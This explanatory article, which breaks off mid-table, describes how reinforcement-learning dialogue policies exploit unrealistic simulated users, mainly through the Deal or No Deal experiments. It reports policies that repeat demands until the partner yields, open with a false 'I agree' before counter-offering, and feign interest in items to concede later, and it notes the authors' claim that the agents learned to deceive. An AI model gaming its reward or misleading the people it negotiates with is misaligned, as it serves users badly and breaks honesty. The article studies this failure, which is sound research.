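# How dialogue policies exploit the quirks of simulated users

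## Training a dialogue policy with a simulated partner

A dialogue policy is the rule by which a conversational system chooses what to say or do next, given the conversation so far. The system might book flights, bargain over goods or help someone draft a letter. Researchers have trained such policies by reinforcement learning since the late 1990s. The system tries different actions, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more of it. This can take thousands of conversations, and people are slow and expensive to train with, so a program called a user simulator usually plays the human side. The simulator or other agent that a policy converses with during training is its training partner. Some policies score well only because their training partner responds in ways no person would, and they then serve people badly.

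The case for simulators is largely that recorded dialogues are too few to cover the states a system can encounter. Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006), in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques*, put the annotated dialogue collections of their day at around a thousand conversations, while one research system distinguished some 10⁸⁷ dialogue states. Recordings also contain only strategies already tried, whereas a policy trained with a simulator can try new ones. Simulated practice also spares real users the clumsy early stages of training. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) therefore treats simulation as a starting point, after which the system continues learning from humans.

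### One training episode

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) taught a neural network to bargain in English. Both sides see the same pool of five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each side also receives a private, randomly generated list of point values, which serves as its goal and makes the whole pool worth 10 points.

The policy generates a message word by word, drawing each word from the probabilities its network computes, until it draws an end-of-turn marker. The partner, a network trained to imitate human bargainers, replies in the same way. They alternate until one of them produces a marker that ends the conversation. Each then separately outputs a division of the items. If the two divisions match, the policy's reward is the value of the items it won; otherwise, both sides get nothing. The training program then adjusts the policy's parameters slightly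 to make the choices it made in high-reward conversations more probable. Lewis and colleagues used 4,086 simulated conversations.

Present-day assistants can be trained in much the same loop. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) give the simulator a one-line intent, such as rewriting a text concisely, that a language model extracted from a real chat log. The assistant isn't shown the intent and must infer it from the simulator's messages. The conversation ends when the simulator emits a special token or after five exchanges, a limit that covers 91% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats between people and OpenAI's models. Two other language models, which are shown the intent, then score the whole conversation from 0 to 10, and the reward is the average of their scores.

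### The objective and the update

In a complete conversation c, uₜ is the simulated user's turn t and aₜ is the policy's reply. The history hₜ is all the information available to the policy when it replies, g is the simulated user's goal, and θ is the policy's adjustable parameters. Older booking systems reduced hₜ to a record of which details were unknown, known or confirmed, and aₜ was an act such as "request the departure city". With language models, both hₜ and aₜ are text.

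The probability of a conversation is a product with two factors per turn, a decomposition that Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, spell out:

P(c) = ∏ₜ S(uₜ | g, earlier turns) · π_θ(aₜ | hₜ)

Here S is the simulator and π_θ the policy. If R(c) is the reward for the conversation, training tries to maximise the average reward over all the conversations that this pair might produce:

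J(θ) = E[ R(c) ], with c drawn from P

When the policy receives a reward at each turn, R(c) is the sum of those rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later ones. *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Kwan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the objective in this form.

Nobody can list every possible conversation, so the training program samples some and estimates from them the direction in which J rises fastest. Taking the logarithm of P(c) turns the product into a sum. The simulator's terms in that sum do not contain θ, so they vanish on differentiation, and what remains is the basic policy gradient:

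∇J(θ) = E[ (R(c) − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) ]

The program then moves θ a small step in this direction. This makes every choice the policy made in the conversation more probable if the reward was above a usual level b, and less probable if it was below. Lewis and colleagues use a version of this called REINFORCE, in which b is the running average of past rewards and each word counts 0.95 times as much as the word after it. Suppose the average is 5 and a deal earns 8. The last word then gets a weight of 3, and a word ten places earlier gets about 1.8. A failed deal, which earns 0, would give the last word a weight of −5. The method is crude because it credits every word in a better-than-usual conversation, including words that did nothing to improve the result. It works only because the effects of chance tend to cancel out over many conversations.

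Although S drops out of the gradient, it still determines which conversations the average covers. Suh and colleagues describe the user in standard reinforcement learning terms as the environment's transition function, which determines what situation follows each action. The same policy has one expected reward with the simulator, J_S, and a different one with people, J_H. Developers want a high J_H, but the update increases J_S in whatever way the simulator allows.

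### Three kinds of user simulator

The oldest kind of simulated user still in wide use runs on hand-written rules and an agenda. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) describes the standard design, which dates from 2007. The program draws a goal, such as finding the address of a cheap restaurant downtown. It turns the goal into a stack of pending acts: state the price range, state the area, request the address and, at the bottom, say goodbye. After each system turn, the program pushes new acts onto the top, such as the answer to a question, and removes acts that have become unnecessary. Developers like agendas because they need little or no training data and keep the simulated user on its goal. However, Kwan and colleagues note that the rules are laborious to write and require people who know the domain.

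A second approach trains the simulator on recorded dialogues to predict what a user would say next. The first such model, from 1997, based its predictions only on the system's latest act, so it could contradict itself. Schatzmann and colleagues give the example of a simulated traveller who asks to fly from New York and, one question later, asks to fly to New York. *A Sequence-to-Sequence Model for User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) replaced this with a neural network that uses the whole dialogue history. Today developers fine-tune a large language model on the human side of chat logs. The attraction is realism, including vague and badly worded requests. But the logs record particular people talking to particular systems. For example, the main simulator of Suh and colleagues was trained on conversations that users had with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May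 2024.

The third kind is a general-purpose language model instructed to play a user. It needs no human dialogues, and a developer can change its behaviour by editing a paragraph. Suh and colleagues use a prompt from earlier work that instructs the model to make vague demands at first, avoid effort and make occasional mistakes. In *ToolTurns* (2026), the prompted user withholds details such as dates and places until the agent asks for them. However, prompts control the simulator only loosely. *TurnFlow* (2026) found that a free-form simulator could drift from its scenario or disclose facts at the wrong time, while a rigid template could not adapt to the model under test. It uses a separate component to decide what the user should do and a language model only for the wording.

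*ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) returns to the agenda for the same reason. A language model edits an explicit stack of goals, and a second step words the reply. On retail tasks with a large Qwen3 model, this raised the score for simulator behaviour from 73.1 to 91.3 out of 100. The score measures whether the simulator keeps to its goal, its instructions and the facts. It doesn't measure how closely the simulator resembles people, so a simulated customer can follow its script perfectly and still be far more patient than real customers.

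The prompted models imitate human users poorly. Naous and colleagues compared statistical properties of simulated and human messages on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A prompted 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model scored 0.51, and a model of the same size fine-tuned on chat logs scored 0.86. The test conversations came from the same collection as the fine-tuned model's training data, which favours that model, but the gap is wide.

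### Partners that stay fixed and partners that learn

Most work treats the user as part of the environment and trains only the system, so the partner's parameters stay fixed while the policy learns. Lewis and colleagues started their policy from the imitation model and trained it against a fixed imitation model. They call this self-play, although only one of the two models learned in this setup. When they tried updating both, the models' language moved away from human English.

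Other researchers deliberately train both sides. Kwan and colleagues trace this approach to a 2014 negotiation system by Georgila and others, in which two agents learned concurrently and needed no separate simulator. In *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (2022), the simulator and the booking system first imitate human dialogues, and then both receive a reward of 1 if the conversation meets the user's goal and 0 if it does not. This reward has no term for sounding or acting like a person. In the notation above, S now has parameters that change during training. The two learners can therefore develop new habits that neither had at the start, while a policy trained with a fixed simulator can adapt only to the simulator's existing errors.

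### Where the reward comes from

Some rewards are a fixed function of the conversation's outcome, such as the value of the items won in a negotiation. *Towards End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Agents for Information Access* (2016) uses a reward of this kind for a system that helps a user find an entry in a database. The system earns 2 points if the right entry comes first in the results, and this reward falls in equal steps to 0.4 for fifth place. The system loses 1 point for failure and 0.1 for every turn, and a conversation that runs past ten turns counts as a failure.

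For agents that act through software tools, the natural outcome to check is the final state of a database. *MUA-RL* (2025) trains agents to talk to users and call tools, and tests them in simulated retail and airline customer service, each with its own database. A developer can check at the end whether the database contains the right order or booking. When there is no real database, a language model can infer the state from the agent's tool calls, as in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), where another model compares the inferred state with the one expected for the scenario. This still checks an outcome, but the result depends on the models' judgement.

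When a user wants open-ended help, there is no database to check for success, so a simulated rater scores the conversation in place of a human judge or a real user. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, finds that rewards have grown more elaborate along with the simulated users, from a single signal of task success to dedicated models that score qualities such as empathy. The rater may be separate from the partner, like the two judges Suh and colleagues use, or it may be the partner itself. Naous and colleagues train simulators that write a private reaction and a rating from 1 to 5 before each reply, and use those ratings as the reward. This cuts the computation for a training run by more than half. The ratings from their largest simulator had a rank correlation of 0.45 with ratings that Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred from real users' conversations, which makes them informative but leaves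 plenty of room for error.

A simulated partner can distort training even when the reward depends on the outcome. Zheng and colleagues point out that a simulator that reveals its constraints too early, or invents helpful details, can lead an agent to the correct final state. The final check is then accurate, but the agent has not shown that it could have obtained the same information from a person.

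### What counts as simulator exploitation

Simulator exploitation means gaining reward from simulated responses that real people would not give. Schatzmann and colleagues report an early instance in which flight-booking policies asked for every missing detail in a single turn because the simulated users supplied them all. Exploitation does not require intent or any representation of the simulator as a simulator, only an update that reinforces whatever happened to earn reward.

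A gap between J_S and J_H is not enough to establish exploitation, because some simulators are easier to interact with. In experiments by Suh and colleagues, the initial assistant scored 68.5 out of 100 with a prompted simulator and 60.9 with one fine-tuned on human messages, before it had trained with either. The relevant measure is how much of the improvement during training depends on responses that people would not give.

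A policy that has failed to learn does badly with the simulator as well as with people. Kwan and colleagues describe the usual causes. A poorly initialised policy seldom completes a task, so it seldom receives a reward to learn from, and in long tasks the only reward may come at the end. Developers often respond by having the policy imitate expert dialogues first. A policy that exploits the simulator, by contrast, has high scores during training, and they may still be rising.

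A badly chosen reward is harder to distinguish from a flaw in the simulator. Suppose a booking system's penalty for each turn is so large that hanging up brings a higher reward than finishing the booking. The system would learn to hang up on real callers too, so a perfectly lifelike simulator would not prevent the problem. One way to tell the two problems apart is to imagine replacing the simulator with people and keeping the same reward rule. If the bad behaviour still brings a higher reward, the rule is at fault. Suh and colleagues similarly separate answers that exploit a judge's biases, such as a preference for length, from a policy that exploits a wrong model of how users react.

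When a simulated rater gives a poor answer a top mark, the fault may lie in the simulator or in the scoring rule. If the rating stands in for the user's own verdict and no user would have given that mark, the rating is an unrealistic response, and a policy that earns it is exploiting the simulator. If people applying the same scoring rule would also give the answer a top mark, the rule is at fault.

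Some tactics also work on people. Lewis and colleagues found that their negotiators sometimes feigned interest in worthless items in order to concede them later. In one dialogue with a human, only the two hats had any value to the model, at 5 points each. It first proposed keeping everything but the ball. When the person refused, it proposed taking only the hats, and the person agreed. The model scored 10 out of 10 and the person 6. Since a person accepted the deal, the gain did not depend on any quirk of a simulator, though one may object to the bluff as dishonest.

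Some tactics both work on people and exploit the simulator. Pressure, flattery or a well-timed concession may move people a little and a simulator a great deal. Only the extra effect on the simulator is exploitation, and its size is unknown until someone tests the policy on people.

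## Why optimisation finds the partner's errors

Let e(π) be the difference between a policy's expected reward with the simulator and its expected reward with people:

J_S(π) = J_H(π) + e(π)

The error e(π) is positive when π does better with the simulator than it would with people, and negative when it does worse. The error depends on the policy as well as the simulator. A simulated traveller may be accurate for a system that asks one question at a time and badly wrong for one that asks six at once.

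Training looks for the policy with the highest J_S. Let π_S be that policy and π_H the one that does best with people. Since J_S(π_S) is at least as large as J_S(π_H), substituting the first equation and rearranging gives

e(π_S) − e(π_H) ≥ J_H(π_H) − J_H(π_S) ≥ 0

The policy that training selects has an error at least as large as that of the best policy for people. The difference between the two errors is at least as large as the reward lost with people by selecting that policy instead of the best one. If the error were the same for every policy, training would still select the best policy for people, and only the reported score would be wrong.

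Selection favours positive errors even when the errors average zero. Suppose a hundred policies do equally well with people, and the simulator's errors in scoring them are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the top-scoring policy in simulation will look about 2.5 points better than it is. With ten thousand policies, the figure is about 3.9. Real simulators may also overestimate how well policies do on average, as *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found when it compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 people.

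Reinforcement learning changes a policy in small steps instead of choosing one from a finished list, but the same reasoning applies to each step. J_S rises fastest in the direction ∇J_H + ∇e, and training estimates only this sum. Early on, a booking system improves by learning to ask for the travel date, which helps with any partner. After the easy improvements, ∇J_H may be close to zero, and most of the remaining gradient can come from the error e.

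### How large the gap can be

The size of the error depends on how differently the simulator and people reply. Take a history and the policy's latest message, and compare the probabilities of each possible reply from a person and from the simulator. The total variation distance dₜ is half the sum of the absolute differences. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two never give the same reply. If the total reward for a conversation always lies between 0 and R, then

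|J_S(π) − J_H(π)| ≤ R · Σₜ E_H[ dₜ ]

Here E_H is an average over the policy's own conversations with people, and dₜ counts as 0 once a conversation has ended.

The proof of this bound replaces the simulator with a person one turn at a time. In one set-up, the person answers the first k turns and the simulator answers the rest. In the next, the person answers the first k + 1 turns. The two set-ups differ only in who gives reply k + 1, which follows a history that the policy produced with a person. The person's and the simulator's replies can be paired so that they match with probability 1 − d. If they match, the rest of the conversation has the same probabilities in both set-ups. If they don't, the final reward can differ by at most R. Each replacement therefore changes the expected reward by at most R times the average distance at that turn, and summing over the turns gives the bound.

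The result is a form of the simulation lemma, which dates from 2002. *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (2023) proves a version for policies that use the whole history, as dialogue policies do. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) states one for dialogue with a reward at every turn. The maximum total reward then grows with the length of the conversation, and an early wrong reply affects all the later rewards. If the error at each turn stays the same, lengthening the conversation from 10 turns to 20 multiplies the paper's bound by almost four.

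These are worst-case figures and often far too pessimistic. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) points out that the original lemma can count a total probability greater than 1 as wrong. The bound above has the same weakness. With a distance of 0.25 over four full turns, it allows a gap of R, a limit that holds trivially.

The distance also counts differences that have no effect on the reward. If people accept an offer with "OK, fine" and the simulator always writes "That works for me", the distance is 1 even though both accept. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the scene badly, but it can still give every policy its correct value. For dialogue, it makes more sense to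 compare acts such as accepting, refusing and leaving, provided neither the policy nor the reward depends on the exact wording.

### An invented example: insisting on a demand

Suppose a negotiating policy can either propose a compromise or insist on its full demand. A compromise earns 6 points with either partner. Insisting earns 10 if the partner yields within ten turns and nothing otherwise. The figures are made up, but trained negotiators have behaved similarly in experiments.

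The simulator yields with probability 0.3 at each turn and never leaves. The chance that it holds out for ten turns is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, so insisting earns

10 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) ≈ 9.7

A person yields with probability 0.1, walks away with probability 0.25 and otherwise keeps talking. For the policy to succeed at a given turn, the person must have stayed through all the earlier ones, which happens with probability 0.65 per turn. Insisting therefore earns

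10 × 0.1 × (1 + 0.65 + 0.65² + … + 0.65⁹) ≈ 2.8

Insisting scores 9.7 with the simulator but only 2.8 with people, while compromise scores 6 with both. A policy trained with this simulator will learn to insist, and will score about 3.2 points lower with people than if it compromised.

The change can be gradual. If the policy insists in a fraction p of its conversations and compromises in the others, its simulated score is about 6 + 3.7p and its score with people is about 6 − 3.2p. Training therefore rewards every small increase in p, even though each one makes the policy worse for people.

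The bound is nearly exact here. Between the simulator and the person, the probabilities of the three reactions differ by 0.2 (yielding), 0.25 (leaving) and 0.05 (continuing), and half the total is 0.25. A person who faces this policy takes part in about 2.8 turns on average, so the bound is 10 × 0.25 × 2.8, or about 7.0, and the actual gap is about 6.9. They are close because almost every difference in reaction has the greatest possible effect. The person has left and the policy gets nothing, while the simulator has either yielded or will probably do so later.

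### What recorded dialogues leave out

Developers commonly check a simulator by measuring how well it predicts the user's next turn in recorded human dialogues. That gives an average over the histories in the recordings. The bound requires an average over the histories that the trained policy produces with people, and the two can be very different.

In the same example, if the system in the recordings insisted on one turn in a hundred and the simulator were perfect on the other ninety-nine, the simulator's average distance from people on the recordings would be 0.0025. A developer who put this number into the bound would expect a gap of at most 0.25 points, even over ten full turns, but the gap for a policy that always insists is 6.9. Dann and colleagues argue more generally that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at a single transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly.

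The mismatch grows with each turn. If people are the users in both cases, their factors cancel when one divides a history's probability under the new policy by its probability under the recorded system, π_D. What remains is

∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) / π_D(aₜ | hₜ)

If a system insists at random on one turn in a hundred, a policy that always insists is a hundred times as likely as that system to insist on a given turn, and a million times as likely to insist on three turns in a row. A thousand dialogues with that system would almost certainly not include three such turns in a row.

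If a dialogue history never occurs in the recordings, the simulator's response to it doesn't affect how well the simulator fits them. For example, if no recording contains a fourth demand, a simulator that gives in at that point fits the recordings as well as one that hangs up. The simulator's behaviour there depends on how its rules or network happen to extend from familiar cases. Recording more conversations with the same cautious system adds very little information about what people do when another system pesters them.

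Long disputes are also hard to simulate accurately because people who lose patience leave. In the example, only about 12% of people are still present for a sixth demand. If people differ in patience, those who remain are mostly the patient ones. A simulator trained on their replies will be more tolerant than the public, unless it also learns when people leave.

Schatzmann and colleagues described much of this problem in 2006, before neural networks became dominant in the field. They warn that a simulator with low perplexity (a standard measure of how well a model predicts a sequence of actions, where lower is better) may still respond unreasonably in situations missing from the data. Simulators are attractive because they let a policy try new strategies, but those strategies also take the policy into those situations.

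Even in familiar situations, the simulators of the time were rough. Schatzmann and colleagues report that about 35% of the better models' simulated actions matched something the real user did at that point, against 20% for the simplest model. They acknowledge that the measure is harsh, because it penalises plausible replies that the user did not give.

Some flight-booking policies learned to ask for every detail at once because none of the simulators represented how people become less cooperative, and misunderstandings more frequent, when a system makes many requests. The usual evaluation couldn't reveal this, because researchers tested each policy on the same kind of simulator it was trained on. When a 2005 experiment tested policies on different simulators, some that had seemed good failed. Schatzmann and colleagues expected these policies to do much worse with people, but they report no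 human test.

Wang and colleagues show that training directly on recorded conversations avoids the simulator but has a coverage problem of its own. Once the new policy departs from the recorded system's behaviour, it enters conversations that the recordings don't cover, and their bound on the resulting loss also grows with the square of the number of turns. For example, a tutor trained only on error-free transcripts has never had to recover from its own mistakes.

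### The parallel with learned environment models

In model-based reinforcement learning, a program builds a model of its surroundings from recorded experience, then trains a policy inside that model. A user simulator fitted to human dialogues is such a model, with a person as the surroundings. The same failure occurs in this field, where it is known as model exploitation, and *RENEW* (2026) calls it the central vulnerability of the approach. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the same reason as above: training relies on the model in situations that the new policy reaches, which may differ from those in the data.

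In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a neural network to imitate a video game in which the player dodges fireballs thrown by monsters and the score is the number of time steps survived. The network learned from 10,000 plays with random moves. A second, much smaller network then learned to play inside the imitation. In some early experiments, it found two tricks that don't work in the real game. It could move in a way that kept the imitated monsters from ever firing, and it could make fireballs vanish as they formed.

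Ha and Schmidhuber gave the cheating network access to the internal state of the imitated game, which made the flaws easier to find. A dialogue policy normally sees only the partner's messages, so it must discover weaknesses from the replies and the reward. These are enough in the earlier arithmetic example, where a policy can learn that insisting increases its reward without any information about why the partner yields.

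*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it rates one policy strictly above another that is strictly better in reality. The paper proves that, when policies can vary continuously and the model does not give every policy the same value, any difference between the model's ranking and the true ranking implies that at least one such pair exists. The differences therefore cannot be confined to ties. The result also holds when only nearly optimal policies are considered.

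The proof compares the gradients of a policy's value in the model and in reality. If changing some policy in a given direction raises its value in the model and lowers it in reality, a small step in that direction produces a reversed pair, meaning two policies ranked one way in the model and the other way in reality. If no policy can be changed in this way, the two rankings must agree. The theorem covers only finite sets of states and actions, and it proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that training will find it or that the loss will be large.

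Large reversals are avoidable if the model is accurate enough for the length of the task. The paper limits the reward at each step to between 0 and 1, and defines δ as the greatest total variation distance at any step. It then calculates how many steps one can plan ahead before a reversal of more than ε points, in both directions, becomes possible. For ε = 1, this safe horizon is about 11 steps if δ is 0.01 and only 3 steps if δ is 0.25. However, δ must hold in every situation, including those missing from the data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that such a maximum is hard to assess in practice.

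Dann and colleagues give another reason to expect optimisers to be good at finding errors. They prove that searching for the policy whose value a model misjudges most is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward is a measure of the model's error at each step. The usual algorithms are therefore well suited to the search. But ordinary training maximises the sum of real reward and error, and may find a good policy before it finds a bad exploit.

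Using a learned model doesn't always lead to exploitation of its errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards on a task in which a two-jointed arm has to swing upright. Its explanation is that the program looks only a short way ahead and replans after every step, so real observations keep correcting it. A policy trained entirely with a simulated user gets no such correction until it talks to real people.

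### What makes exploitation easier

More training gives the policy more chances to find a weakness and more updates in which to learn to exploit it. In *Discriminative Deep Dyna-Q*, Su, Li and colleagues (2018) trained policies to book cinema tickets using a rule-based simulator that stood in for real users and a neural user model that supplied extra practice. In one version, the neural model's parameters stayed fixed and it supplied nine times as much experience as the rule-based simulator. The policy's success rate with the rule-based simulator fell from 35% after 100 rounds of training to 24% after 200 and zero after 300. A policy trained without the neural model improved from 45% to 79% over the same period.

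The experiment was small, with three runs per version and 50 test dialogues per run, and the final evaluation also used a simulator. Poor practice data could also ruin a policy without any exploitation in the strict sense. Still, the result shows that extra practice with an inaccurate partner can harm a policy. When the neural model supplied only four times as much experience and kept learning from the rule-based simulator, the success rate reached 81%.

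A partner's weakness is easier to exploit repeatedly when its replies are predictable. Suppose an exploit requires ten particular replies in a row. If the partner gives each one 99% of the time, the exploit works in about 90% of attempts. At 70% per reply, it works in about 3%, so the policy is seldom rewarded for it and is unlikely to learn it.

Ha and Schmidhuber varied the randomness of the imitated game with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, where the imitation was almost deterministic, the player survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the imitation but only 193 in the real game, fewer than the 210 achieved by random moves. At 1.15, it survived for 918 steps in the imitation and 1,092 in the real game. Raising the temperature to 1.30 lowered the real score to 753, because the imitation had become too difficult to learn from.

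Lowering the temperature in this experiment made the imitated monsters more predictable, but at the lowest temperature they also never fired, so the player had no reason to learn to dodge. A dialogue simulator that always produces the most typical reply could have a similar fault if it leaves out uncommon reactions such as anger or a sudden change of mind. Randomness alone does not prevent exploitation. The simulated negotiator in the invented example yields at random, yet the policy profits because it can keep asking.

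That partner's inability to leave causes more of the problem than its willingness to yield. The table shows the results of correcting one fault at a time while keeping the ten-turn limit. Compromise earns 6 points in every case.

| Partner | Chance of yielding per turn | Chance of leaving per turn | Points from insisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original simulator | 0.30 | 0 | 9.7 |
| Simulator that yields as rarely as people | 0.10 | 0 | 6.5 |
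| Simulator that leaves as often as people | 0.30 | 0.25 | 5.5 |
| Person | 0.10 | 0.25 | 2.8 |

Insisting still beats compromise when the simulator yields at a realistic rate but never leaves, because the policy loses almost nothing from a failed demand and can try again. When the simulator leaves at a realistic rate, compromise works better, even though the simulator yields three times as readily as a person.

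Designers have long been able to simulate a user who gives up. Schatzmann and colleagues describe a model by Olivier Pietquin that includes a variable for whether the user hangs up. A more common substitute is a small penalty for each turn. Su and colleagues subtract 1 point per turn, award 80 for a successful booking and deduct 40 for a failure. A policy trained on this scoring gains from ten more turns if they raise the chance of success by more than about 8 percentage points. But their human testers could abandon a conversation that seemed hopeless or dragged on, and the researchers counted that as a failure.

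A turn limit also restrains a persistent policy, but only if the limit is short. Raising the limit in the invented negotiation from ten turns to twenty would increase the score for insisting from 6.5 points to 8.8 with the simulator that yields as rarely as people do but never leaves. With real people, the extra turns would add less than a tenth of a point, because almost everyone would already have yielded or left.

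## Repeating a demand until the partner yields

Two well-documented experiments, one at Facebook AI Research in 2017 and one at Stanford in 2018, produced policies similar to the invented negotiator that insists on its full demand. In both, a policy practised against a model that imitated human bargainers. The model tended to give way, so the policy learned to hold out. People who negotiated with the same policies often failed to reach a deal.

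### The partner in "Deal or No Deal?"

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues from pairs of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The dialogues cover 2,236 scenarios, each with its own items and point values. Every item is worth something to at least one player, and some are worth something to both, so the two players can't both score the full 10 points. After ten turns, the players may give up, which earns both nothing. About 80% of the pairs reached a deal, and the average score was 6.0.

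The imitation model learned to predict these dialogues word by word, given only one side's values. It wrote fluent English, though when two copies talked to each other, 76% of their messages were already in the training data. It compromised too readily, partly because there are fewer ways to write an acceptance than a counter-offer. A particular acceptance such as "deal" is therefore often more probable than any particular counter-offer, even when holding out would earn more.

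A fixed copy of this model served as the training partner for reinforcement learning. Lewis and colleagues also tried a planning method that they call dialogue rollouts, which works while the policy is talking:

1. The policy drafts ten candidate messages.
2. For each candidate, it simulates the rest of the conversation five times, writing the lines of both sides.
3. It predicts the final division in each simulation and counts its own points, weighted by the probability it assigns to that division.
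4. It sends the candidate with the highest average.

The policy has no access to the other side's values, so it simulates the partner's replies using only its own model of how bargainers usually respond. Rollouts can therefore exploit a simulator even without reinforcement learning. If the simulated partner gives in too easily, the rollouts overestimate how well stubborn messages work, and the policy sends those messages to a real person.

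### Scores with the model and with people

The researchers tested four policies on new scenarios, against both the imitation model and Mechanical Turk workers. Most workers did not seem to realise they were talking to a machine. The scores below are each policy's own points, and a failed deal counts as 0 except in the last column.

| Policy | Score with imitation model | Deals with imitation model | Score with people | Deals with people | Score per deal with people |
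|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Rollouts | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Both | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

Reinforcement learning raised the score against the training partner by 1.7 points but lowered it with people by 0.4. This widened the gap between the two scores from 0.7 points for the imitation model to 2.8, and adding rollouts widened it to 3.7.

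Most of that last gap comes from failed negotiations. The combined policy earned 8.0 points per deal with people, not much less than the 8.8 it earned per deal with the imitation model. But people agreed to a deal in only 57.2% of conversations, so the policy averaged 4.6 points over all conversations. If people had agreed as often as the imitation model did, that average would have been about 7.6.

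Lewis and colleagues give no standard errors for these averages, so the drop from 4.7 to 4.3 may be chance. A later experiment on the same game, with about 100 conversations per policy, had standard errors between 0.3 and 0.4 points. The table does show that a large gain in simulation brought no visible gain with people. Rollouts alone raised the average score with people from 4.7 to 5.2, so planning with a faulty partner can sometimes help.

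The paper nevertheless describes its trained agents as better than the imitation model at negotiating with humans. That is true of points per deal and of the margin over the other player. The imitation model scored 1.1 points less than the people it faced, while the combined policy scored 0.4 points more. But the combined policy earned no more than the imitation model overall. It outscored its human partners because they earned only 4.2 points on average, compared with 5.8 for the imitation model's partners.

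### Rephrased demands and false agreement

Lewis and colleagues found that their reward-seeking policies tended to rephrase the same demand at every turn, which worked better on the imitation model than on humans. People often preferred getting no points to giving in to an opponent that would not compromise. Conversations with people averaged 7.2 turns for the combined policy and 5.3 for the imitation model.

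The workers may also have had little money at stake. When the researchers collected their human dialogues, they paid 15 cents per conversation, plus 5 cents for a maximal score. If the same terms applied in the tests, a worker who refused a poor deal lost points but no pay. People with more money at stake might tolerate a stubborn partner for longer.

In one published dialogue, the policy and a person divide three balls, a book and a hat. The balls are worthless to the policy, so it offers them in return for the book and the hat. The person refuses and asks for the book, leaving everything else to the policy. The policy answers "Ok" but then claims the book and one hat, repeating its original demand in different words. The person checks that all the balls are included and accepts. The policy gets 10 points and the person 6, twice what the person's own proposal would have brought. Persistence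 did no harm here because the first offer was sensible. The policy could also compromise, and in another dialogue it gave up all three books and settled for 7 points.

The "Ok" in that exchange resembles a habit that human partners found frustrating. The combined policy often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the habit comes from the human dialogues, where people usually write "I agree" near the end of a negotiation and the other side seldom keeps bargaining. A model that imitates these dialogues learns that little bargaining follows such words, even when the same message contains a counter-offer. The policy therefore gains by putting the words before a demand, although a human reader notices the contradiction.

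The researchers didn't test this explanation, which they could have done by removing the opening words and measuring how often the imitation model still accepted. But it fits the behaviour well, and it shows how a policy can exploit a correlation in the training data that is unrelated to whether an offer is attractive.

### Whether feigned interest counts as exploitation

The same policies sometimes asked for worthless items and later gave them up as if making a concession. In the dialogue over two hats described earlier, this tactic worked on a person, so that success didn't come from exploiting a simulated user's quirks.

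Lewis and colleagues find that repeating a demand works less well on people than on the imitation model. They mention numerous cases of feigned interest but give no success rates for either partner, so it is unclear whether that tactic also worked better on the model.

It is also unclear whether the policy was bluffing. Lewis and colleagues write that their agents learned to deceive, which they note requires a hypothesis about what the other side believes. But a policy that opens by demanding nearly everything and retreats when refused would produce the same transcript without any such hypothesis. The difference matters for judging the policy's honesty, but a policy can exploit its partner whether or not it intends to deceive.

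### Why the imitation model gives in, and a harder partner

*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) traces the stubbornness to the human data. About 80% of the recorded dialogues end in a deal, so a model that imitates them tends to agree whether or not the terms are good. In the paper's example, the trained policy negotiates with an imitation model that values the hat at 7 points and the books at nothing. The policy asks for the balls, the hat and one book, and its partner offers the balls and one book. The policy asks again for the balls and the hat, and the partner accepts. The partner is left with two worthless books and 0 points, the same as it would have earned by walking away, while the policy gets 8.

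Chawla and colleagues also had the trained policy negotiate with a copy of itself. Both copies kept repeating their demands, and neither tried to compromise. The policy had never trained against an opponent as stubborn as itself, which would have exposed the problem immediately.

They tried two remedies. One changes the reward, using a formula that the economists Fehr and Schmidt proposed in 1999 to describe people who dislike unequal outcomes. With the settings that Chawla and colleagues call fair, a policy that scores x points while its partner scores y receives

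x − 0.75 · |x − y|

An 8–0 deal then brings a reward of only 2, and a 6–6 deal brings 6. The other remedy keeps the selfish reward but changes the training partner. The researchers first trained one selfish and one fair policy against the imitation model, then used each as a partner for new policies. Any conversation that reached 20 utterances ended with no points for either side, so a policy that pressed too long against a partner that would not yield could score nothing.

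Each of the six resulting policies negotiated with nearly 100 people.

| Reward | Training partner | Policy's points | Person's points | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.79% |
| Selfish | Fair policy | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.44% |
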